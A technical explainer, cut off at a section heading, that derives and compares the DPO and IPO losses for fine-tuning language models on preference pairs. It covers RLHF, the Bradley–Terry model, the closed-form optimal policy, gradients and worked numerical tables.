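# Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO): the objectives, their use as baselines, and when they are smooth

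## Preference pairs, reward models and the objective with a KL penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are methods for fine-tuning a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) to correct a tendency to overfit that they had found in DPO. Both methods simplify an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and nearly every symbol in their losses comes from the mathematics of RLHF.

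### What a preference pair records

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, the preferred y_w (w for winner) and the dispreferred y_l (l for loser). Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and the student has to pick the better one. Most people can choose between them, even though nobody has a formula for scoring such poems. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements like this are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

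In the textbook procedure, a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on high-quality example answers) generates two responses to each prompt, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. In practice, the responses and labels can come from other sources. For summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues reused human preferences between outputs of a different, though similarly trained, SFT model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations released by Anthropic, each ending in two responses from an unknown large language model. For film reviews, a sentiment classifier replaced the human labellers and picked the more positive of two continuations. A book chapter published by Manning names two main challenges with preference data, the cost and complexity of collecting it and the need for responses from the model being trained. In every case, the distribution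 that produced the compared responses is called the sampling distribution, μ.

Labellers also disagree. Rafailov and colleagues asked several people to judge the same pairs of summaries. People agreed with each other 87% of the time when one of the two systems that wrote the summaries was clearly worse, but only 65% of the time when the systems were close in quality. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define a preference as the probability p(y ≻ y′ | x) that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ as a response to x. Each label is one draw from that distribution, so a dataset with one label per pair records an outright win even where the true probability is 65%.

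### A language model as a policy

"Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the action is a whole response, and the policy π is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability of a response as the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

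log π(y | x) = log π(y_1 | x) + log π(y_2 | x, y_1) + … + log π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. A response of 200 tokens with probability 0.5 each has log-probability −139, which is a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Such numbers mean little by themselves, and longer responses nearly always have lower ones. Comparing the same response under two models is more informative. This takes little compute, because a single pass of an existing response through each model gives the log-probabilities of all its tokens, which are then summed.

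The reference policy π_ref, used for comparison, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually the SFT model. For the Anthropic dialogues no SFT model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by training an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses alone. The quantity log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is positive if training has made y more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

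### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF begins by turning votes into scores. It usually does so with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that

p(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

If two responses have rewards 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) = 0.73, so 73% of people should prefer the first. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Preference data can therefore determine only the differences between rewards for a prompt, not their absolute level. The assumption also restricts which combinations of preferences are possible. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then σ(2), or 88%, must prefer A to C. No set of rewards can reproduce a cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

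The reward model r_φ is itself a neural network, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Engineers fit it by logistic regression, which means minimising the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)).

A pair contributes 0.31 to this loss if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response 1 lower.

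With the reward model in hand, the policy stage looks for the π that maximises

E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy itself. It equals zero when the two policies coincide and is positive otherwise. The objective subtracts β times this divergence from the expected reward, where β > 0. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was fitted, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

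Text consists of discrete tokens, so we cannot differentiate this objective directly through the sampling step. The standard remedy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates responses from the current policy, scores each with r_φ minus β times its log-ratio, and shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. PPO also needs a critic, a further network that estimates expected reward. Liu and colleagues list the critic's computation and memory use among PPO's drawbacks. Newer algorithms such as GRPO drop the critic but still repeatedly sample and score responses.

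Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in this pipeline. The first replaces pairwise comparisons with one score per response. The second assumes that the reward model stays accurate on text the policy produces later, which may differ from the training data. DPO avoids the second because it has no separate reward model, but it still makes the first. The researchers designed IPO to avoid both.

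### The optimal policy in closed form

The objective of the policy stage has an exact solution, on which both DPO and IPO rest. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in an appendix, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the same course, goes through it slowly. Fix one prompt and leave x out of the notation. With the KL term written inside the expectation, the task is to

maximise E_{y∼π}[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

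Division by −β turns this into a minimisation with the same solution:

minimise E_{y∼π}[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms merge into one:

minimise E_{y∼π}[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))].

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not in general sum to one. Let Z be their sum, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and let q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Then q is a distribution, the denominator equals Z q(y), and the task becomes to

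minimise KL(π ‖ q) − log Z.

Z depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, and on nothing else, so the choice of π affects only the KL term. Gibbs' inequality states that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The minimum therefore lies at π = q:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, or π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by an exponential of its reward. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, where the better one has a probability of 10% under π_ref and a reward higher by 1. The optimal policy then raises that probability to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The derivation allows π to be any distribution, so a neural network of a given size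 may only come near the optimum.

The formula cannot be used directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of just twenty tokens, and each would need a pass through the reference policy and another through the reward model. Z could be estimated by sampling responses from π_ref and averaging exp(r(y)/β), but at β = 0.1 a response that is better by one unit of reward counts 22,000 times as much, so the estimate depends on a few rare samples. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating Z takes a lot of computation for this kind of problem. Even if Z were known, generating text from π* token by token would require a similar sum for every partial response.

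Z does vanish from comparisons. For two responses to the same prompt, taking logarithms of the closed form and subtracting gives

log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π*(y′)/π_ref(y′)] = (r(y) − r(y′))/β.

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses this same relation to explain IPO, with a different reward in the place of r.

### The margin, and a warning about letters

The left-hand side of that relation makes sense for any policy, optimal or not. For a preference pair it is the margin:

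h = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]

The margin h measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one. It is zero at the start, when π = π_ref. Suppose the reference policy assigns log-probabilities of −40 to y_w and −42 to y_l, and the policy after some training assigns −39 and −45. Then h = 1 − (−3) = 4, and at β = 0.1 this margin would be optimal for a reward difference of 0.4. In code, as Lambert shows, computing h takes three subtractions among four summed log-probabilities. Some papers use "margin" for βh, which is a difference of rewards, but here it means h without the factor β.

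Let β be the weight of the KL penalty in DPO, and τ its weight in IPO. A larger value of either holds the policy closer to π_ref. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use τ for both methods, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also uses τ for the penalty weight. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses λ, and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) states the IPO loss with β. Only the letter differs, and in all of these papers IPO's target for h is one divided by twice the penalty weight.

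*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) inverts the parameter, giving the KL term weight 1/β and setting the IPO target to β/2, so a large β means a weak penalty. A reader who carries β = 0.1 from Rafailov and colleagues into these formulas gets a penalty weight of 10 instead of 0.1 and an IPO target of 0.05 instead of 5. Some papers invert τ in the same way, writing DPO with 1/τ in place of β. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses another form of IPO, which multiplies h by the penalty weight and compares the product with 1/2. The best value of h stays the same, but the loss and its slopes are multiplied by the square of the weight, which affects any statement about how curved the loss is.

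The closed form relates the reward difference to the margin h, which is much easier to compute. Computing h takes two passes through the policy and two through the reference policy, on responses already in the dataset. Computing the reward difference requires a trained reward model, and using it to train the policy requires a reinforcement-learning loop. DPO and IPO skip both stages and train the policy directly on the labels. DPO applies a classification loss to h, while IPO fits h to a target value.

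## How DPO turns preferences into a classification loss

The closed form in the previous section gives the best policy for a known reward. With preference data, the reward is unknown, and the labels record only which response people chose. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solve the formula for the reward, which gives every policy a reward for which it would be optimal. Fitting that reward to the labels trains the policy.

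### From the closed form to the loss

With the prompt x back in the notation, the closed form is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the term β log Z(x) cancels, as in the previous section:

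r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = βh

Here h is the margin of the optimal policy. The probability that people prefer y_w is therefore

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(βh).

This expresses a fact about human choices through the policy alone. The optimal policy is unknown, but we can estimate it by maximum likelihood, as with any unknown in a statistical model. We put a trainable policy π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the weights of the network, and look for the θ that makes the observed labels most probable. The probability of the labels is the product of σ(βh) over all pairs. Its negative logarithm, averaged over the pairs, is the DPO loss:

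L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(βh)], where h is now the margin of π_θ.

This is the reward-model loss of RLHF with r_φ(x, y) replaced by β log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. The loss is also the classification loss used in logistic regression. The input is a pair of responses, the classifier's score is βh, and the class is which response won.

Z(x) also cancels when the preference data rank more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry, treats a ranking of K responses as a series of choices, first the best of all K, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. The probability of each choice is exp(reward) for the chosen response divided by the sum of exp(reward) over the responses still available. Adding β log Z(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which leaves the probability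 unchanged.

When labellers disagree about a pair, the expected loss is lowest at a finite margin h. If a fraction p of them prefers y_w, the expected loss is −p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh), which is lowest when σ(βh) = p. For p = 0.65, the best margin is 6.2 with β = 0.1 and 1.2 with β = 0.5. If every label favours y_w, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which is the problem that led to IPO.

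### The gradient

The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), so the derivative of −log σ(βh) with respect to h is −βσ(−βh). The reference policy is frozen, so only the two log-probabilities under π_θ change with θ. The chain rule gives

∇L_DPO = −E[β · σ(−βh) · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x))].

Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction and so increases h.

The difference in the last brackets sets the direction of the step, towards a higher log π_θ(y_w | x) and a lower log π_θ(y_l | x). But the same network computes both probabilities, and a step that increases h can still make both responses less likely, as a later section explains. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the same factor βσ(−βh) multiplies every term, so a good sentence in a dispreferred response gets the same weight as the bad sentence next to it.

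The weight σ(−βh) is the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong label. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks a pair wrongly by a large margin, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a large margin. Rafailov and colleagues give the correct sign in their main text, but their appendix mistakenly prints the weight as σ(βh), which would give more weight to pairs already in the right order.

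The parameter β appears twice in the gradient. In front, it scales all gradients equally. This factor largely cancels in the training runs of Rafailov and colleagues, because they used RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Inside the weight, β determines how quickly a pair loses influence as its margin h grows. The weight falls to 0.12 at h = 20 if β = 0.1, but at h = 4 if β = 0.5.

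The pair from the previous section shows the sizes involved. The reference log-probabilities are −40 for y_w and −42 for y_l, and after further training the policy assigns −38 and −45. The log-ratios are +2 and −3, so h = 5. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and βh = 0.5. The model then gives y_w a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.622 of winning the comparison. The loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474 and the weight is 0.378. Before training, when h = 0, the loss was 0.693 and the weight 0.5. Other margins at β = 0.1 give these values:

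| Margin h | βh | Loss | Weight σ(−βh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −5 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair at h = −20 has about 130 times the weight of a pair at h = 50, so training concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks incorrectly, including any that are mislabelled.

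### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of the method without the weight can make the language model degenerate. Their evidence is a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises log π_θ(y_w | x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l | x), with an optional coefficient to weaken the second term. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the model trained this way wrote a word or two from the post and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They kept this baseline in their sentiment experiment but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue experiments because its responses were generally meaningless, which they attribute to minimising likelihood without constraint.

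That explanation fits the mathematics, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. With a constant weight, the objective keeps improving as y_l becomes less likely, and a pair at h = 50 gets the same weight as one at h = 0. In DPO, the weight shrinks roughly like e^(−βh) once the margin h is large, so pairs already in the right order by a wide margin hardly affect the network.

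Using a constant weight also removes the reference policy π_ref, and with it the KL penalty, because π_ref appears in the DPO gradient only inside σ(−βh). The repeated "when" therefore shows that training needs some restraint, but not whether the emphasis on badly ordered pairs matters in itself. The published evidence is also limited to two sample texts, with no measured comparison.

### The implicit reward and Theorem 1

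A separate reward model can output any number for any response. The implicit reward is more constrained because it comes from a probability distribution, which has to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for every reward function there is still an implicit reward that gives the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy.

The DPO paper calls two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since f(x) cancels from every comparison, so preference data cannot distinguish them. This does not matter for choosing a policy, because equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) multiplies every term π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z.

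By Theorem 1, if β > 0 and π_ref gives every response a positive probability, then every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] for some policy π. The closed form gives the optimal policy π_r for any reward r, and inverting it shows that r(x, y) − β log Z(x) equals β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. Because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, subtracting it from r gives a reward in the same class.

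In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 10% and 90%, let the rewards be 1 and 0 and β = 1. Then Z = 0.1e + 0.9 = 1.172 and log Z = 0.159. The shifted rewards are 0.841 and −0.159, and multiplying the reference probabilities by their exponentials gives the optimal policy of 23% and 77% without further normalisation. Rewards of 11 and 10 would give log Z = 10.159, so the shifted rewards and the policy would be the same.

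Each class contains only one such reward. If r and r + f(x) both had this form, for policies π and π′, then π′(y | x) would equal π(y | x) exp(f(x)/β). Both policies sum to one over y, so f(x) must be zero. DPO thus fixes the arbitrary level of the rewards by choosing the only level at which Z(x) = 1. At that level, the optimal policy can be found without computing a sum.

Rafailov and colleagues use the same normalisation to explain part of the instability of PPO. The term β log Z(x) does not affect which policy is best, but without it the gradient estimates in reinforcement learning can vary widely from one sample to the next. Engineers compensate by subtracting a baseline, which the implicit reward does not need. The baseline is either a learned critic, which can be hard to train, or the reward of a human-written response, which serves as a rough estimate of the term.

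### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy because a change of variables connects their objectives. That policy is the right one, and DPO reaches it, only if the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels, the data cover the responses, and the policy class can represent the optimum.

When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO still gives the same policy as RLHF, provided that RLHF fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the same data and the policy is unrestricted. Both methods therefore make the same error. For example, if majorities of 73% prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting rewards are all equal. The DPO loss is then lowest at the reference policy, where its expected value is 0.693, even though each pair has a clear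 majority preference.

Disagreement between groups causes an error that is harder to notice. Suppose that 60% of labellers strongly prefer A, with a reward difference of 4, and the other 40% prefer B just as strongly. A then wins 59.6% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fits this population the same way as one in which everybody slightly prefers A, with a reward difference of 0.39. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses A 98% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this bias towards the majority to the assumption that preferences are uniform. The remedies they list include EM-DPO, which learns the distribution of preference types, and MinMax-DPO, which limits the largest regret of any subgroup.

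The coverage premise concerns responses that appear in no pair. Suppose three responses A, B and C are equally likely under the reference policy, and the dataset compares only A with B. A policy that gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% has the same margin, log 2, as one that gives them 2%, 1% and 97%. The DPO loss is therefore the same for both, and nothing in it penalizes the shift to C. RLHF has no labels for C either, but it computes its KL penalty on samples from the current policy. The divergence from the reference is 0.06 for the first policy and 0.94 for the second, so the penalty would discourage the shift unless the reward model happened to score C highly.

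Song and colleagues (2024) make a related general argument that DPO needs global coverage to reach the optimal policy, as Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) report in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. Global coverage means that no policy in the class gives any response more than C times its reference probability, for some constant C. Song and colleagues' counterexample is an implicit reward that is close to the true one but belongs to a policy far from the reference. Gopalan and colleagues doubt that DPO training could produce that reward. They also show that DPO can go wrong even under full coverage if the policy class is too small.

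### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

The closed form assumes an unrestricted policy, but a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Training restricts the policy further. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* counts early stopping, weight decay and a single pass through the data as constraints, since each limits which policies training can reach.

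When the allowed policies do not include the optimum π*, RLHF and DPO generally choose different policies because they measure the distance to π* differently. RLHF picks the allowed policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*), an average over responses that the policy produces. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO picks the allowed policy whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, averaged over the compared pairs and weighted by the number of comparisons of each pair. DPO's choice therefore depends on how often each pair occurs in the dataset. If the allowed policies include π*, both distances can be zero and the weights do not matter.

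*New Desiderata* uses a small test with three responses to compare a policy trained with DPO to one trained with RLHF using the true reward, with the same weight-decay penalty added to both. The two policies were nearly identical without the penalty and diverged as it grew. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) similarly finds that, with unlimited data and exact optimisation, RLHF and DPO share a solution when the reward class and the policy class are both adequate, although they approach it along different paths and at different rates. It treats a policy class that is too weak as a separate case.

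Gopalan and colleagues give an example of how badly the restricted case can turn out. Three responses, a_1, a_2 and a_3, have true rewards 1, 2 and 0, so a_2 is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ and assigns them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes a_1 more likely and a_2 less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than a_3. Nearly all comparisons in the dataset are between a_1 and a_3.

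People prefer a_1 to a_3 with probability σ(1), or 73%. The margin of that pair is θ, so DPO sets βθ close to 1, which makes θ close to 1/β. At β = 10 the policy becomes roughly 37%, 30% and 33%. The best response has lost probability and is now less likely than the second-best, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with the true reward would move to about θ = −0.05 and raise the average to 1.02. DPO fails here even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly and perfect minimisation of the loss, so neither noise nor the optimiser is the cause.

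The formal result assumes a large β because the general argument relies on a linear approximation that is accurate only near the reference policy. In this example the margins are exactly linear in θ, so the direction of the error is the same for every β. The error does depend on the counts. If a_1 versus a_2 and a_2 versus a_3 occur equally often, it appears once a_1 versus a_3 occurs more than about 3.6 times as often as either of them. Drawing pairs from the reference policy would produce all three equally often, and DPO would then move in the right direction. The example is therefore most relevant to datasets reused from other sources, where the mix of comparisons may have little to do with π_ref.

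As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a free parameter for each response in a training pair, with a penalty that confines these parameters to changes in reward that would leave the RLHF optimum where it is. The parameters can then fit labels that the policy cannot. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the general preference dataset UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,000 questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. The improvement is sizeable, but its cause is less certain, because the free parameters also let the loss fall without the policy changing, which could protect the model from overtraining regardless of the size of the policy class.

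### A disputed further premise

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs one more condition: the RLHF-optimal policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. This condition can fail. Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −60 for y_w and −40 for y_l, the true reward difference is 1 and β = 0.1. The optimal margin is 10, which reduces the log-probability gap from 20 to 10. Under the optimal policy, y_l is still about 22,000 times as likely as y_w.

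DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum in this case. The derivation of the DPO loss uses only the difference between the rewards, and the equation p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(βh) holds whichever response the optimal policy favours. If 73% of the labels favour y_w, the expected DPO loss is lowest at σ(0.1h) = 0.73, that is, at h = 10. This is also the RLHF optimum, so both methods put the two responses in the same wrong order. Yang and colleagues describe RLHF's preference for y_l in such a case as the optimal trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty. The wrong order results from the objective that both methods share and from a poor reference policy.

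In their theorem, Yang and colleagues describe DPO as maximising log σ(βh) for the preferred response, which would increase h without limit. This is accurate when every label for the pair marks y_w as preferred. When the labels follow Bradley–Terry proportions, the minority of opposite labels keeps the margin at 10. The gap that Yang and colleagues find between DPO and RLHF therefore comes from one-sided labels, and labels are always one-sided in a dataset with only one label per pair.

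## How IPO turns preferences into a regression target

The case for IPO also begins with one-sided labels. If people always prefer y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce that preference probability of 1 only with an infinite reward difference, because σ(z) is below 1 for every finite z. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues substitute this difference into the closed form π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) and find that y′ gets a probability of zero. This holds for every β, since an infinite difference divided by β is still infinite. The KL penalty then has no effect on the optimum, and its effect weakens gradually as preferences approach unanimity.

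### Why labels are one-sided, and what protects RLHF

People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of their labels is often unanimous. If 80% of people prefer y, three labels for the pair all agree 52% of the time, and five labels all agree 33% of the time. Language models have so many possible prompts and responses that the same pair rarely comes up twice, so most pairs have only one label, which is necessarily one-sided.

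RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, and a perfect fit would need the same infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice underfit, partly because engineers regularise them, and that this protects the policy. If the reward model stops at a difference of 3, the optimal margin is 30 at β = 0.1 and 3 at β = 1, so β still controls how far the policy moves. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. The researchers cite earlier RLHF work on the importance of regularising the reward, but they do not measure the effect. They acknowledge that early stopping can limit overfitting in DPO. Their objection concerns the policy that minimises the DPO loss, and a short training run may end far from that policy.

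### The general objective ΨPO

To find a loss without this weakness, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first write down a family of objectives, which they call Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO):

maximise E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy produces y, and the sampling distribution μ produces an opponent y′. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function of the probability that people prefer y. The objective has the same form as the policy stage of RLHF, with the reward replaced by g(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))]. The same derivation therefore gives the optimum:

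π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ)

RLHF corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. This function is the inverse of σ, so if the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) is simply r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives

g(y) = r(y) − E_{y′∼μ}[r(y′)].

The last term is the same for every y, so the optimum is the same as for RLHF with reward r and penalty weight τ, and DPO has this optimum too.

Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. A certain win is worth infinitely much, and no finite penalty can outweigh it. A bounded Ψ avoids this. The simplest choice is the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name. The reward is then the expected win rate against μ:

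p(y ≻ μ) = E_{y′∼μ}[p(y ≻ y′)]

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the optimal margin between two responses cannot exceed 1/τ, even if every label is one-sided.

### From win rates to a loss on labels

It would be possible to estimate these win rates with a model and then run reinforcement learning, but that would bring back the costs that DPO avoids. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead turn the closed form into a regression problem. Let h(y, y′) be the margin of y over y′. At the optimum, for every two responses,

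h(y, y′) = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/τ.

The squared error in this equation, averaged over independent draws of y and y′ from μ, is

E[(h(y, y′) − (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/τ)²].

The optimal policy makes this zero. The win rates are unknown, but each comparison has a label I, which is 1 if the labeller preferred y and 0 otherwise. The next step replaces the difference in win rates with the label:

E[(h(y, y′) − I/τ)²]

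Averaged over all pairs, the two losses differ only by a constant, even though the average of I for a single pair need not equal the difference in win rates. If two responses are equally good, for example, their win rates differ by 0, while I averages 1/2.

To see why, expand both squares. The term h² appears in both, and the terms without h do not depend on the policy, so only the products with h matter. Write u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). In E[h·I], the average label multiplying u(y) is p(y ≻ μ). The average label multiplying u(y′) is 1 − p(y′ ≻ μ), because I = 1 means that y′ lost. Since y and y′ have the same distribution, the two parts combine into

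E_{y∼μ}[(2p(y ≻ μ) − 1) u(y)].

Multiplying by the difference in win rates gives the same expression, because the average win rate of a response from μ against another response from μ is 1/2.

This argument holds only if both responses are sampled independently from the same μ. A dataset that always pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model breaks this condition. The loss can still be computed, but the policy that minimises it may not be the one that balances win rate against the KL penalty.

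Each labelled pair can enter the loss in two orders. With y_w first, the label is 1 and the target for h is 1/τ. With y_l first, the label is 0, the target is 0 and the margin is −h, whose square is h². The average of the two terms is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

L_IPO(θ) = E[(h − 1/(2τ))²]

Using both orders reduces the variance of the estimate. The published algorithm also multiplies the squared term by τ, which scales the gradients but doesn't change the best margin.

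### The effect of a finite target

The gradient of this loss is

∇L_IPO = E[2(h − 1/(2τ)) · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x))].

The second factor is the same as in DPO, but the first changes sign at the target. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, the margin of the worked example in which the two log-ratios are +2 and −3. IPO would leave that pair alone, while DPO would keep pushing its responses apart. The slopes of the two losses with respect to h show the difference:

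| Margin h | Slope of DPO loss, β = 0.1 | Slope of IPO loss, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −0.088 | −50 |
| 0 | −0.050 | −10 |
| 5 | −0.038 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.012 | 30 |
| 50 | −0.0007 | 90 |

A negative slope means that gradient descent increases the margin. The DPO slope is always negative and approaches zero as the margin grows. The IPO slope becomes positive when the margin exceeds its target of 5, so training then reduces the margin, more strongly the further it is from the target. The sizes of the DPO and IPO slopes are not comparable because the two losses have different scales.

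*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes the target as a constant margin over the log-ratio of the reference model.

If the reference model's log-probability for y_w is 2 higher than for y_l, the formula in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* sets a target gap of 7 for the trained model. The gap should grow by the same 5 for every pair, whether the worse response contains a typo or a dangerous medical mistake. IPO can distinguish weaker preferences from stronger ones only through repeated or related comparisons with different outcomes.

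### Margins of 13.9 and 3, and of infinity and 5

The simplest comparison of the two optima has only two responses, which μ draws with equal probability. Let p be the share of people who prefer y_w. A response wins half of its comparisons with itself, so the win rates are (p + 0.5)/2 for y_w and (1.5 − p)/2 for y_l. The IPO margin is their difference divided by τ, or (2p − 1)/(2τ). The DPO margin is log(p/(1 − p))/β. At β = τ = 0.1 they are:

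| Share p preferring y_w | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 13.9 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1.00 | infinity | 5 |

If the true preference rate for y_w is 0.8 but the data contain only a single label, for y_w, the IPO margin rises from 3 to 5 and the DPO margin from 13.9 to infinity. If the label favours y_l instead, the margins become −5 and minus infinity. A misleading label still affects IPO, but the error it can cause is limited.

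Part of the difference in the table comes from scale. Near p = 0.5, the DPO margin grows four times as fast as the IPO margin when β = τ. Setting β = 0.4 and τ = 0.1 makes the two margins nearly equal for weak preferences. At p = 0.8, the DPO margin is then 3.5 and the IPO margin is 3. At p = 0.99 they are 11.5 and 4.9, and at p = 1 the DPO margin is still infinite. A fair experiment therefore has to tune β and τ separately.

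A finite margin can still mean a nearly deterministic policy. If π_ref gives each response a probability of 50% and y_w always wins, IPO gives y_w 99.3% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10. DPO gives it 100% in all three cases.

### When the IPO optimum is unique

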